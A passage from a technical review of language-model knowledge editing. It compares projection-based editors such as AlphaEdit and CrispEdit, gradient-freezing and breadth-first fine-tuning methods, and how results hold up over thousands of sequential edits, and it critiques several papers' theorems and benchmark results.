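
With projection, repeated steps reach the same weights as the output penalty did, $(15, 2.5)$, but the value at $k_2$ does not change at any step.

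The total change is 25% longer than without projection. Training is also slower, because each projected step makes only 64% as much progress at $k_1$ as a plain step of the same size.

These drawbacks grow as the protected keys fill more of the space. Let $\rho$ be the length of the part of the edited key that is perpendicular to all the protected keys, which is 0.8 in this example. The shortest update that makes the edit is $1/\rho$ times as long as the unprotected one. For random protected keys, the average of $\rho^2$ is one minus the fraction of dimensions they fill, so the relative update lengths are roughly as follows.

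| Dimensions filled by protected keys | Relative length of the update |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 |
| 50% | 1.4 |
| 90% | 3.2 |
| 99% | 10 |
| 100% | No solution |

If the two-weight memory must also protect $k_3=(0,1)$, it becomes the case in the last row, where the edit is impossible. Even while the edit is still possible, a larger update can do more damage to anything outside the protected set.

### A theorem about crowded memories

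*The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, 2026), a doctoral thesis at the University of Hong Kong, presents this crowding as a general limit on editing. It models a layer as a linear memory with $D$ dimensions that stores $n>D$ facts, with $\alpha=n/D$. It assumes that the keys have length one, that no two overlap by more than $c/\sqrt D$, and that each key's squared overlaps with the others sum to at most $c^2\alpha$.

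An edit must change one stored value from $v$ to exactly $v'$. Guo calls this "perfect generalisation", but it only requires the new value at a single key and has nothing to do with paraphrases. The theorem states that the average change at the other keys is then at least

$$\frac{c}{\sqrt D}\,\|v'-v\|\left(1-\frac1\alpha\right)$$

The proof goes as follows:

1. The smallest update that makes the edit also changes the value at every other key, in proportion to its overlap with the edited key. A typical overlap is about $c/\sqrt D$.
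2. A second update could cancel these side effects. It must have no effect at the edited key, which leaves $D-1$ free numbers in each row of the matrix.
3. Cancelling every side effect imposes $n-1$ conditions on each row. Since $n$ is larger than $D$, there are more conditions than free numbers, and about $n-D$ facts keep the interference from step 1.
4. Averaging over all the facts multiplies that interference by $(n-D)/n$, which is $1-1/\alpha$.

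The stated assumptions are too weak for this conclusion, because they only limit how large the overlaps can be. For example, four keys in three dimensions satisfy both conditions with $c=1.1$, the value that the thesis uses for Llama-2-7B, when one key points straight up and the other three lie flat at 120 degrees to each other. The theorem then implies an average side effect of at least 16% of the edit. But the upright key is perpendicular to the others, so editing its value changes nothing else.

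The proof requires random keys. With more than $D$ random keys, the other keys almost certainly span the whole space, so an edit without side effects is impossible, as in the example with three keys in two dimensions. Step 3 still assumes the size of the remaining interference instead of deriving it. A least-squares calculation for random keys gives a root-mean-square change of $\sqrt{(1-1/\alpha)/D}$ times the size of the edit. With the thesis's values for Llama-2-7B, $D$ = 4,096 and $\alpha$ of about 2.1, the change is 1.1%, close to the theorem's 0.9%.

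The thesis then derives a budget of about 13 edits for Llama-2-7B, after which the accumulated change exceeds a tolerance of 0.1. This number is much less reliable, because the derivation assumes that the edits are independent but adds up their interference as if it always pointed in the same direction. Independent side effects partly cancel, so their total grows with the square root of the number of edits, and the same inputs would allow about 160 edits. The budget also depends on the tolerance, which Guo chose to match the point where losses on TriviaQA became measurable. Tolerances from 0.05 to 0.15 give budgets from 6 to 19.

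In the thesis's own tests, Llama-2-7B retained 90.8% of 5,000 TriviaQA facts after 10 ROME edits and 84.1% after 15, which roughly fits the budget. The fit is worse for MEMIT, where the theory predicts a budget of about 38 edits across three layers, but retention had already fallen to 83.7% after 25.

The budget also does not carry over to other ways of editing. With KLOD, Llama-3-8B kept 86% of its predictions on zsRE's unrelated prompts after 3,000 edits to a single matrix. Small changes in stored values often leave the top answer the same. Guo also acknowledges that the theorem covers only linear storage, whereas real models combine features non-linearly. The theorem's useful conclusion is therefore only that some side effects are unavoidable in a crowded linear memory with random keys.

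### Null spaces of activations

In a real layer, the activations that enter a weight matrix act as the keys. If a weight change $\Delta W$ satisfies $\Delta W a=0$ for every activation vector $a$ that some reference text produces, the layer's output on that text stays the same, and so does everything computed from it. These weight changes form the null space of the activations.

AlphaEdit restricts MEMIT-style updates to this null space. Adam-NSCL, a 2021 method for learning tasks in sequence, applies the same restriction to gradient steps. For activations that the null space covers exactly, the protection holds for updates of any size.

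The condition is also very strict. One down-projection in Llama-3-8B has 14,336 input dimensions, so 14,336 independent activation vectors would leave no null space. In practice, editing methods use an approximate null space that includes directions in which activations are weak. According to Ikram and colleagues, AlphaEdit has to loosen this approximation so much to make its edits that it harms the model's general abilities.

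### How CrispEdit chooses its directions

Ikram and colleagues protect the model's outputs instead of its activations. CrispEdit starts from a constrained problem,

$$\min_\theta\ L_{\text{edit}}(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad d\big(L_{\text{cap}}(\theta),\,L_{\text{cap}}(\theta_0)\big)\le\varepsilon$$

where $L_{\text{cap}}$ is the loss on reference text, in their experiments samples from Wikipedia. If the distance $d$ were simply the difference between the two losses, the second-order approximation would again require a model at a minimum. They avoid this by using a Bregman divergence. For a single prediction, with $f_\theta$ for the model's logits and $\ell$ for the loss, it is

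$$\ell(f_\theta)-\ell(f_{\theta_0})-\nabla\ell(f_{\theta_0})\cdot(f_\theta-f_{\theta_0})$$

The last term subtracts the change that the slope at the original weights predicts. The remainder and its gradient are both zero at those weights, whether or not training has converged.

With cross-entropy, this expression equals $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\theta_0}\,\|\,p_\theta)$, the same divergence that the output penalties used. The formula does not depend on the correct answer, so the constraint covers any change in the model's probabilities, including an accidental improvement. De Cao and colleagues argued for this standard.

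For small changes, the average divergence is about $\tfrac12\Delta^\top G\Delta$, where $G$ is the Gauss–Newton matrix:

$$G=\mathbb{E}\big[J^\top H_f\,J\big]$$

$J$ contains the derivative of every logit with respect to every weight, and $H_f$ is the curvature of the loss with respect to the logits. For a language model with cross-entropy loss, $G$ equals the Fisher matrix. If $G\Delta=0$, the output probabilities don't change to first order, so the linear term in the loss vanishes too.

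For a single down-projection in Llama-3-8B, $G$ would have about $3.4\times10^{15}$ entries. CrispEdit uses an approximation called K-FAC, which takes advantage of the form of the gradient. One token's gradient for a weight matrix is $\delta a^\top$, the error signal times the incoming activations, and K-FAC averages the two parts separately:

$$G\approx A\otimes S,\qquad A=\mathbb{E}[aa^\top],\quad S=\mathbb{E}[\delta\delta^\top]$$

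The Kronecker product $\otimes$ multiplies each entry of $A$ by the whole of $S$. Storing $A$ and $S$ takes about 222 million numbers. But K-FAC treats activations and error signals as unrelated and ignores interactions between layers.

Editing then takes five steps:

1. Run the reference text through the original model and compute $A$ and $S$ for each matrix to be edited.
2. Find the eigenvectors of $A$ and $S$, which are the principal directions of the layer's inputs and of its error signals. Pairing input direction $j$ with output direction $i$ gives a curvature equal to the product of their eigenvalues.
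3. Block the pairs with the highest curvature until they account for a share $\gamma$ of the total.
4. For each batch of edits, rotate the gradient into these directions, set the blocked entries to zero and rotate it back.
5. Update the weights with the result, and return to step 4 for the next batch.

Here is a small invented case with two input directions and two output directions. Each cell gives the product of the eigenvalues.

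| | Strong input (9) | Weak input (1) |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive output (4) | 36 | 4 |
| Insensitive output (0.5) | 4.5 | 0.5 |

The total is 45. The top left entry holds 80% of the curvature, so with $\gamma=0.7$ CrispEdit blocks only that entry. A method that uses only activations would have to block the whole strong-input column, including changes that barely affect the model's output.

Ikram and colleagues prove a general version of this for one layer. If $\Delta W a=0$ for all the reference activations, the layer's output doesn't change, so $J\Delta=0$ for every reference example. Then $\Delta^\top G\Delta=0$, and since $G$ is positive semidefinite, $G\Delta=0$. Every weight change in AlphaEdit's null space is therefore also in CrispEdit's. The reverse need not hold, because a change in this layer's output may not affect the output of later layers.

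The proof concerns exact null spaces, but both methods use approximate ones, with different thresholds. AlphaEdit's stricter condition protects the reference text against updates of any size, whereas zero Gauss–Newton curvature guarantees this only for small updates.

The optimiser may weaken the protection further. CrispEdit's published algorithm projects the gradient before the update, and its listed optimiser is Adam. If Adam rescales each weight's step after the projection, the step can leave the permitted directions. In the two-key memory, the projected gradient $(0.64,-0.48)$ would become roughly $(1,-1)$ on the first step, which would change the value at $k_2$ by −0.2 per unit step instead of zero.

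Ikram and colleagues compared the approximations on an image classifier small enough to compute the full Hessian. They trained it to read handwritten digits, then fine-tuned it on pictures of clothing while projecting each step. The Gauss–Newton matrix and K-FAC preserved digit recognition almost as well as the full Hessian for a given accuracy on clothing, and the activation-based projection did worse. In that test they recalculated the permitted directions whenever the weights had changed by more than 25%, whereas CrispEdit calculates them only once for a batch of edits to a language model.

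### Results on 3,000 edits

In the main test, Llama-3-8B-Instruct received 3,000 zsRE edits. The model then answered questions freely after a short instruction to answer, and another language model judged its answers. The last two columns give results on benchmarks of instruction following (IFEval) and school mathematics (GSM8K).

| Method | Reliability | Generalization | Instructions | Mathematics |
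|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 2.1% | 1.7% | 69.3 | 73.5 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 46.8% | 43.1% | 45.0 | 50.0 |
| Adam-NSCL | 16.6% | 15.5% | 29.6 | 39.5 |
| AlphaEdit | 70.1% | 60.6% | 47.7 | 45.5 |
| LocFT-BF | 69.5% | 59.7% | 70.1 | 75.5 |
| CrispEdit | 80.5% | 69.0% | 67.9 | 76.0 |

CrispEdit made the most edits and kept both benchmark scores close to the original. Each benchmark used only 200 questions, so a difference of one or two points is within sampling error. Once the curvature had been computed, CrispEdit took about four minutes to make the edits, compared with over seven hours for AlphaEdit.

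Plain fine-tuning also learned the edits, since it and CrispEdit both scored 99.1% under teacher forcing. They differed when the models generated answers without teacher forcing and had to end them. In one example, the edit target for the status of the Cebu flowerpecker, a bird, was "endangered species". The plainly fine-tuned model repeated the phrase until it reached the length limit, which the judge counts as wrong, while the CrispEdit model wrote it once. Much of CrispEdit's advantage in reliability therefore comes from preserving the model's ability to write normally.

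CrispEdit's advantage over other editors depends on the prompt. Without the instruction to answer the question, its reliability on zsRE fell to 57.4%, still above AlphaEdit's 48.1%, but AlphaEdit was more reliable on CounterFact (50.5% to 38.4%) and on WikiBigEdit, a set of real changes to Wikidata (73.9% to 28.4%).

The results were also weaker on a smaller model. After 3,000 zsRE edits to the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, CrispEdit's reliability was 77.8%, but the model's instruction-following score fell from 48.3 to 32.8. LocFT-BF had lower reliability (71.4%), but the score fell only to 42.0.

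### How much reference text the projection needs

Ikram and colleagues fixed $\gamma$ at 0.9 and varied the number of Wikipedia samples used to estimate the curvature. They again made 3,000 edits from zsRE to Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

| Reference samples | Reliability | Instructions | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain fine-tuning) | 46.8% | 45.0 | 50.0 |
| 10 | 53.6% | 48.8 | 57.5 |
| 50 | 69.8% | 68.3 | 74.0 |
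| 100 | 74.2% | 68.1 | 75.0 |
| 500 | 78.4% | 72.3 | 75.0 |
| 10,000 | 71.2% | 68.4 | 73.0 |
| 100,000 | 69.9% | 68.3 | 72.0 |

A hundred samples were enough to protect these benchmarks. Each sample contains many tokens, and each token contributes an activation vector, so a hundred samples provide far more than a hundred vectors. Beyond 500 samples, reliability fell and protection did not clearly improve, perhaps because the extra text led CrispEdit to block directions that the edits needed.

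The share of curvature to block, $\gamma$, had a larger effect. With 10,000 samples, raising $\gamma$ from 0.7 to 0.99 cut reliability on zsRE from 80.5% to 37.8%. On CounterFact, a low value did more harm, with $\gamma=0.5$ giving 45.5% reliability and a mathematics score of 43.5, compared with 79.4% and 76.5 at $\gamma=0.9$. The main results use the values with the highest reliability in this comparison, 0.7 for zsRE and 0.9 for CounterFact, so these results may slightly overstate how well an editor would do on a new dataset.

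### Benchmarks preserved, neighboring facts damaged

An appendix to *CrispEdit* also reports accuracy on individual unrelated facts under teacher forcing, but it compares the edited model's answers with the dataset's answers rather than with the original model's.

| Method | zsRE | CounterFact |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 37.8% | 89.4% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 22.9% | 47.9% |
| LocFT-BF | 34.5% | 44.6% |
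| AlphaEdit | 32.4% | 69.1% |
| CrispEdit | 32.3% | 55.2% |

CrispEdit prevented more than half of the loss that plain fine-tuning caused on zsRE, but less than a fifth of the loss on CounterFact's neighborhood prompts. The same edited model lost almost nothing on the general benchmarks. AlphaEdit retained neighboring facts much better, but its instruction-following score was only 32.9 on the CounterFact edits.

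The choice of reference text probably explains part of CrispEdit's result. Random Wikipedia samples show which directions matter for processing ordinary English, but they contain few facts close to any particular edit. Those nearby facts also have keys similar to the edited fact's, so protecting them would remove more of the edit's gradient. An obvious test would be to add them to the reference text, but Ikram and colleagues don't report one.

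CrispEdit also trains only part of the model. In Llama-3-8B, it trains five matrices, the MLP down-projections in layers 19 to 23, which hold under 4% of the model's weights. By a rough count, applying it to every matrix in all 32 layers would require storing more than 20 billion numbers for the K-FAC factors, about three times the number of weights in the model. Ignoring interactions between layers would also be riskier if every layer were trained.

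### Freezing weights whose gradients conflict

Collaborative Parameter Learning works on all the weights and needs no curvature. It relies on the gradient overlap described earlier, taken one weight at a time. At every step, Yang and colleagues compute one gradient on the new questions and another on the known ones. A weight moves only if its two slopes have the same sign or one of them is zero. To first order, the change in loss on the known questions is then

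$$-\eta\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{moving}}\frac{\partial L_{\text{known}}}{\partial\theta_j}\,\frac{\partial L_{\text{new}}}{\partial\theta_j}\ \le\ 0$$

because every remaining product is zero or positive. The guarantee covers the average loss and only very small steps. It also permits changes that make the known answers more probable, so in this respect the method resembles rehearsal more than a KL penalty.

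Freezing can stall an edit that projection could complete. In the two-key memory, the first weight would freeze as soon as the value at $k_2$ rose above its correct level. The second weight could compensate, but the edit loss has zero gradient with respect to that weight, so it never changes and the edit stalls. A complete stall is less likely in a language model, which has far more weights.

In *Collaborative Parameter Learning*, Yang and colleagues compare their method with several older ones on the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. Orthogonal Gradient Descent and A-GEM remove gradient components that conflict with old examples, while Gradient Projection Memory projects updates away from old activations. Each table cell gives the share of new questions learned, then the share of known questions forgotten.

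| Method | MMLU | MedQA | ARC-C | CSQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 24.8 / 21.4 | 27.1 / 46.5 | 32.1 / 9.3 | 31.6 / 19.8 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 24.2 / 20.3 | 23.4 / 36.8 | 26.9 / 17.2 | 35.7 / 8.5 |
| Gradient Projection Memory | 24.4 / 17.4 | 27.0 / 45.2 | 31.5 / 7.7 | 30.5 / 14.6 |
| Orthogonal Gradient Descent | 18.9 / 0.7 | 20.2 / 0.2 | 34.0 / 0.3 | 30.9 / 0.1 |
| A-GEM | 19.1 / 0.5 | 22.0 / 0.2 | 34.0 / 0.3 | 30.9 / 0.1 |
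| Collaborative Parameter Learning | 24.8 / 0.0 | 27.4 / 0.0 | 50.3 / 0.0 | 54.0 / 0.0 |

Elastic weight consolidation more than halved forgetting on CSQA, a test of common sense, but nearly doubled it on the science questions in ARC-C. The methods that compare gradients directly almost eliminated forgetting, and the model also learned the most when trained with Collaborative Parameter Learning.

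The zeros come from an easy test, however, because the method was tested on the same known questions it used to decide which weights to freeze. When Yang and colleagues chose the weights using only some of the known questions and tested on the rest, the model forgot between 1.9% and 11.6% of them. That was still 58% to 82% less than with fine-tuning, and less than with rehearsal of the same questions. The model forgot more when the wording changed. In a separate test that used two prompt formats for training and two others for testing, it forgot 98 known MMLU questions, compared with 263 after ordinary fine-tuning.

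This is encouraging evidence for global fine-tuning, since no layer is excluded in advance. But the new material was mostly multiple-choice questions rather than requests to replace one fact with another, and none of the experiments used zsRE or CounterFact.

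## What happens as the number of edits grows

In sequential editing, each edit starts from the weights produced by the previous edit, so side effects accumulate. They may be too small to notice after one edit but can alter most unrelated answers after thousands. Later edits can also undo earlier ones.

### Drift in a linear memory

The linear memory from earlier gives a rough idea of how fast this happens. Suppose its keys have $d$ dimensions, length one and random directions. Edit $i$ changes the value at key $k_i$ by a vector $r_i$ of length $s$, using the smallest update that does so, $r_ik_i^\top$. After $n$ such edits, the value at an unrelated key $k$ has shifted by

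$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}(k_i\cdot k)\,r_i$$

The overlap between two random keys averages zero, and its square averages $1/d$. Because the keys are independent, the cross terms also average zero, so the squared length of the sum averages $ns^2/d$. The typical shift is therefore $s\sqrt{n/d}$. With $d$ = 4,096, the value Guo used for Llama-2-7B, the shift grows as follows.

| Edits | Typical shift, relative to the size of one edit |
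|---|---|
| 1 | 0.016 |
| 100 | 0.16 |
| 3,000 | 0.86 |
| 10,000 | 1.6 |
| 100,000 | 4.9 |

After 3,000 edits, a value that should have stayed the same has moved almost as far as an edited one. Later edits disturb earlier edits as much as they disturb unedited facts, since the keys of earlier and later edits are unrelated.

The calculation assumes that all edits have the same size and that each is computed independently of the others. If each edit instead corrects the value the memory currently returns, the drift after 3,000 edits is slightly smaller, about 0.72. The calculation also describes stored values, which can shift without changing the answer.

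The least realistic assumption is that keys are random. Related facts have similar keys, so edits disturb them much more. For example, a fact's key might have an overlap of 0.1 with the key of each of 100 edits. If those edits change values in unrelated directions, the fact's value shifts by $0.1\times\sqrt{100}=1$ edit size, compared with 0.16 for an unrelated fact. If the changes are all in the same direction, as they might be when 100 organisations move to Glasgow, the shifts add up to 10 edit sizes.

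### Why limits have to loosen

A limit on weight changes has to loosen as the number of edits grows. In the same memory, the total weight change for $n$ edits has a typical length of $s\sqrt n$, so 3,000 edits need almost ten times as much change as 32. An L2 bound tuned for 32 edits would block most of the 3,000.

In the 2022 paper that introduced MEMIT, Kevin Meng and colleagues used a fine-tuning baseline that trained one layer of GPT-J with weight decay, which discourages large weights by shrinking all weights slightly at every step. The best amount of weight decay depended strongly on the number of edits, because more edits need larger updates. They tuned it for 10,000 edits, but someone who receives edits over several years doesn't know the total in advance.

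### Growing weight norms

Looser limits have their own drawback. Gupta and colleagues made 10,000 edits to Llama-3-8B in batches of 100 and tracked the norms of the five edited matrices. The norms grew to more than ten times their original size with MEMIT and about twice with AlphaEdit, and they kept rising throughout.

A transformer adds up the outputs of its layers and computes the answer from the sum, so a layer with larger weights produces larger outputs and has more influence on the answer. Before editing, the MLP in layer 8 produced about 1% of the total length of these output vectors. Its share rose to 7% with AlphaEdit and almost 40% with MEMIT. With MEMIT, the edited layers together produced 85%. Gupta and colleagues argue that the edits succeed partly by outweighing the rest of the model, which they call "importance hacking".

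They tested the two parts of their remedy, ENCORE, separately on CounterFact. The scores below are for Llama-3-8B after all 10,000 edits, and each compares only the probabilities of the old and new answers.

| Method | Edits | Paraphrases | Neighborhood |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 49.7% | 49.3% | 51.3% |
| With early stopping | 65.8% | 57.6% | 50.3% |
| With norm penalty | 85.7% | 77.1% | 58.5% |
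| ENCORE (both) | 88.8% | 78.2% | 60.1% |

Choosing between the two answers at random would score 50%, so MEMIT had effectively lost all its edits. The norm penalty restored most of them, which is good evidence that norm growth was harmful. But ENCORE's neighborhood score is only ten points above chance, even though the model kept its performance on general benchmarks.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, trace the growth to how each update treats the edits before it. They derive upper limits on the norm after $t$ edits for three kinds of editor:

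- Plain MEMIT ignores earlier edits. Each update can add up to a constant amount, so the limit grows in proportion to $t$.
- AlphaEdit adds the keys of earlier edits to a matrix that it inverts to compute the update. That matrix grows in proportion to $t$, so update number $t$ is at most proportional to $1/t$. The sum $1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1t$ grows like $\log t$.
- Their own editor always moves to the weights that a single joint edit would have produced. With equal weighting of old and new facts, the total change is $\Delta_t=B_tA_t^{-1}$, where $B_t=\sum_i r_ik_i^\top$ and $A_t=K_0K_0^\top+\sum_i k_ik_i^\top$. The columns of $K_0$ are keys to protect, and each $r_i$ is the change from the original memory's value. Both $A_t$ and $B_t$ grow in proportion to $t$, so their ratio stays bounded.

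The third editor doesn't need a list of old edits. It stores $A_t$ along with the current and original weights, and updates $A_t$ and the current weights when a new edit arrives.

These limits assume that the keys and the required changes stay bounded in size. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that both can grow along with the weights when a model is close to collapse, so the limits give little protection when it is needed. The exact match with joint editing holds only for a single layer, or for layers edited independently.

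In practice, controlling the norm kept the editor stable for 10,000 edits applied one at a time. Between 1,000 and 10,000 edits on Qwen3-8B with CounterFact, the norm of the first edited matrix rose from 170 to 212, the success rate fell from 98.8% to 91.3%, and the MMLU score fell from 72.5% to 70.5%. But most unrelated answers had already changed after the first 1,000 edits, when locality was only 11.3%, and locality fell to 8.8% by the end.

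### Depth-first and breadth-first training

Fine-tuning can also find a joint solution by returning to earlier edits. Depth-first training completes each edit before starting the next and never goes back. Breadth-first training, the normal procedure outside model editing, makes several passes over all the edits.

The two-key memory shows the difference. Its weights start at (5, 10), and it returns 5 at $k_1=(1,0)$ and 11 at $k_2=(0.6,0.8)$. Suppose two edits ask for 15 at $k_1$ and 21 at $k_2$. Depth-first training moves the weights to (15, 10) for the first edit and then to (17.4, 13.2) for the second. The value at $k_2$ is now 21, but the value at $k_1$ has gone from 15 to 17.4. Another pass over both edits reduces that error to 0.86, a third to 0.31, and the weights approach (15, 15), which satisfies both edits. (Real breadth-first training takes one gradient step per visit instead of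 a full correction, but in this memory it converges to the same weights.)

Yang and colleagues found that existing fine-tuning baselines for model editing were depth-first, and tested breadth-first training with everything else unchanged. They made 1,000 zsRE edits with FT-M, training on one edit at a time in both cases. Each cell gives the depth-first score, then the breadth-first score.

| Model | Reliability | Generalization | Capability | Capability before editing |
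|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 75.3% / 99.7% | 67.2% / 91.8% | 28.3% / 39.3% | 57.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 41.1% / 100.0% | 24.6% / 83.5% | 18.1% / 15.6% | 44.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.7% / 99.8% | 34.6% / 77.6% | 25.4% / 34.3% | 58.5% |

The 1,000 edits to Llama-3 were divided into five groups by the order in which they were trained. At the end of depth-first training, 96% of the edits in the last group still succeeded, but only 51% of those in the first group did. With breadth-first training, at least 97% of the edits in every group succeeded after five passes. Depth-first fine-tuning was therefore unreliable mostly because later edits overwrote earlier ones.

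Capability remained far below its original level, and in Mistral it even fell slightly. The linear memory suggests why returning to old edits isn't enough. Fitting 3,000 random edits exactly in 4,096 dimensions requires larger weights than a single pass produces, and shifts an unrelated value by about 1.65 edit sizes instead of 0.72. Breadth-first training resolves conflicts among the edits, but its loss doesn't include other facts.

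Larger batches helped with this second problem. When Yang and colleagues averaged the gradient over many edits before each step, capability with FT-M rose substantially, though generalization fell slightly. They attribute the improvement to less noisy gradients. Another possible reason is that larger batches mean fewer steps. A pass over 1,000 edits takes 1,000 steps with a batch size of 1 and ten with a batch size of 100. Because an adaptive optimiser's steps are nearly uniform in size, taking fewer of them could by itself reduce the damage.

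### LocFT-BF at 100,000 edits

LocFT-BF uses breadth-first training and larger batches to fine-tune the locations found by the search described earlier. Yang and colleagues increased the number of zsRE edits from 3,000 to 100,000 on Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. With LocFT-BF, reliability stayed nearly perfect and the models' capability stayed close to the original, but generalization declined. Models edited with RLEdit and UltraEdit, the two strongest competing methods, lost capability sharply beyond 20,000 edits.

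They also made 100,000 edits to Qwen2.5-72B, a model about ten times larger. Reliability was 99.80%, but generalization was 57.60%, so about two in five edits failed when the question was reworded. Capability fell only from 64.84% to 62.54%.

It is a little surprising that one matrix can hold 100,000 edits. In Llama-3-8B, the matrix has about 590 weights per edit and only 14,336 input dimensions, so a linear memory of that size couldn't return 100,000 arbitrary values exactly. A language model has an easier task, because it only has to rank the right token first.

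Yang and colleagues call these edits sequential, but breadth-first training shuffles the whole set and returns to every edit on each pass. The result shows that a model can learn 100,000 edits when it trains on them together, but not what happens when the last edit arrives years after the first. The result also isn't evidence about global fine-tuning, which they tested with only 3,000 edits.

### Edits that arrive over time

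To use breadth-first training on a stream of edits, an operator has to keep every earlier edit and train again on all of them together with the new ones. Yang and colleagues suggest doing this for each new edit, or for small groups of edits if some delay is acceptable.

How often the model is retrained from scratch makes a big difference to computing time. LocFT-BF took 0.27 seconds per zsRE edit on Llama-3-8B, so one run over 3,000 edits takes about 14 minutes. Retraining from scratch after every edit would require 4.5 million edit trainings to reach 3,000 edits, which would take about two weeks. Retraining after every 100 edits would take three and a half hours in total. Starting each run from the latest weights could cut this further, but damage from earlier runs might remain.

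The accumulated set of edits also needs maintenance. When Sawe replaced Kiptum as the marathon record holder, an earlier edit naming Kiptum became wrong, and training on both that edit and the new one would teach the model two conflicting answers. Some operators may also not be allowed to keep old edits, for example if they contain private information.

CrispEdit-Seq, a version of CrispEdit for edits that arrive in groups, keeps running statistics instead. Ikram and colleagues start with the two K-FAC matrices that summarise which directions matter for ordinary text. The method then repeats three steps:

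1. Train on a new group of 100 edits, blocking the directions with high curvature.
2. Compute the same two matrices for the text of those edits.
3. Average them into the running matrices, so that the next group also avoids directions that matter to these edits.

The storage doesn't grow with the number of edits. The table compares the method with others after 3,000 zsRE edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. As before, a language model judged freely generated answers to questions asked with and without an instruction before them.

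| Method | Reliability, with instruction | Reliability, question alone | Mathematics | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 2.1% | 2.9% | 73.5 | – |
| Sequential fine-tuning | 3.6% | 0.9% | 6.5 | 9 minutes |
| AlphaEdit | 70.1% | 48.1% | 45.5 | 7.3 hours |
| CrispEdit-Seq | 71.1% | 72.8% | 74.0 | 44 minutes |
| CrispEdit, all edits at once | 80.5% | 57.4% | 76.0 | 4 minutes |

Ikram and colleagues argue that this result challenges the view that depth-first training is unsuitable for sequential editing. It does show that a method can keep most old edits without training on them again. But CrispEdit-Seq still trains on all the edits in each group of 100 together, so the test is easier than one where edits arrive one at a time.

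Neighboring facts were not well protected either. After 3,000 CounterFact edits, teacher-forced accuracy on neighborhood prompts fell from 89.4% to 52.3%, slightly worse than with ordinary CrispEdit.

### One method in three papers

LocFT-BF has the best published results with large numbers of edits. Two other teams have rerun it, with quite different outcomes. All the scores below are for Llama-3-8B-Instruct after 3,000 edits.

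| | Yang and colleagues | Ikram and colleagues | Jeong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring of edits | Free generation | Free generation after an instruction, with a judge | Teacher forcing |
| zsRE reliability | 98.97% | 69.5% | 99.93% |
| CounterFact reliability | 99.73% | 61.1% | 99.77% |
| CounterFact generalization | 33.23% | 41.6% | 55.83% |
| CounterFact capability | 57.13% | – | 41.92% |
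| Capability before editing | 57.26% | – | 62.11% |

The low reliability in the second column probably comes from free generation rather than weak training. In the same rerun, LocFT-BF scored 99.1% on zsRE under teacher forcing, so the model had learned almost every token of the targets. Without teacher forcing, it scored 69.5% with an instruction before the question and 25.2% with the question alone.

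One likely cause is whether training taught the model to stop after its answer. Yang and colleagues add an end-of-answer token to every target, because without it edited models typically continue with irrelevant or incorrect text. Ikram and colleagues took their baselines from EasyEdit and don't mention adding one. They let the model write until it reaches a full stop, a line break, an end token or the 40-token limit. Their judge rejects answers with repeated or contradictory content, so a model that gives the right answer and then keeps writing could fail. In the free-generation check by Jeong and colleagues, who used the official LocFT-BF code, almost every answer matched the target exactly. That fits the explanation, but only a rerun with and without the end token would confirm it.

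Scoring can't explain all of the disagreement about generalization. Teacher forcing gives partial credit on long targets, but only 40 of the 3,000 CounterFact targets in the third column have more than one token. With free generation, Jeong and colleagues still measured 53.0% on paraphrases, 20 percentage points above the original result.

The software used for fine-tuning may affect how well edits generalize. When Yang and colleagues reimplemented LocFT-BF in LlamaFactory, a general fine-tuning library, CounterFact generalization on Llama-3 rose from 33.2% to 71.5%, while reliability and capability barely changed. They suggest that the difference comes from details such as whether the loss is averaged over tokens or over whole examples.

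It is harder to explain why capability fell by 20 points in one paper and 0.1 in the other. Both teams averaged the same five benchmarks, but they must have run them differently, because even their scores for the unedited model differ by five points. That alone doesn't explain the difference in capability loss. Batch size strongly affects capability, but it isn't an obvious explanation, since Jeong and colleagues took their settings from the original paper and trained in batches of 100. They also found no loss on zsRE.

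The other rerun is closer to the original result. After the CounterFact edits, Ikram and colleagues measured 69.4 on MMLU (69.5 before) and 74.0 on school mathematics (73.5 before). The model's instruction-following score fell from 69.3 to 65.0. They used chat formatting and gave the model eight worked examples for the mathematics questions. Perhaps a model trained on thousands of very short answers needs such examples to keep writing out its reasoning, and does much worse without them. This is a guess, and the 20-point loss remains unexplained.

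The papers also disagree about larger numbers of edits. Ikram and colleagues repeated their zsRE test with 10,000 edits, again with an instruction before each question.

| Method | Reliability, 3,000 edits | Reliability, 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|
| CrispEdit | 80.5% | 77.4% |
| LocFT-BF | 69.5% | 53.5% |
| AlphaEdit | 70.1% | 0.3% |

They attribute the drop in LocFT-BF to the limited capacity of the single layer it trains, whereas CrispEdit trains five. A shortage of capacity at 10,000 edits seems unlikely, because Yang and colleagues reported nearly perfect reliability on the same model with ten times as many edits. Jeong and colleagues trained the same matrix on 150,000 edits, and reliability under teacher forcing was still around 90%.

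More plausibly, the model still held the edits but stated them less cleanly. CrispEdit's scores suggest this, because its reliability with the question alone fell from 57.4% to 31.1% while its score with an instruction hardly changed. A teacher-forced score at 10,000 edits would help settle this, but Ikram and colleagues report one only for 3,000. The test also used ordinary CrispEdit, with all the edits available at once, so it doesn't show how CrispEdit-Seq would perform on a longer stream.

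The main LocFT-BF results don't include locality, so none of these disagreements concerns it. Yang and colleagues report capability "in place of" locality, arguing that capability is a more direct and rigorous test of whether editing disturbs other knowledge and abilities. The zsRE rerun by Jeong and colleagues suggests otherwise, since capability held steady while almost half of the model's predictions on unrelated prompts changed.
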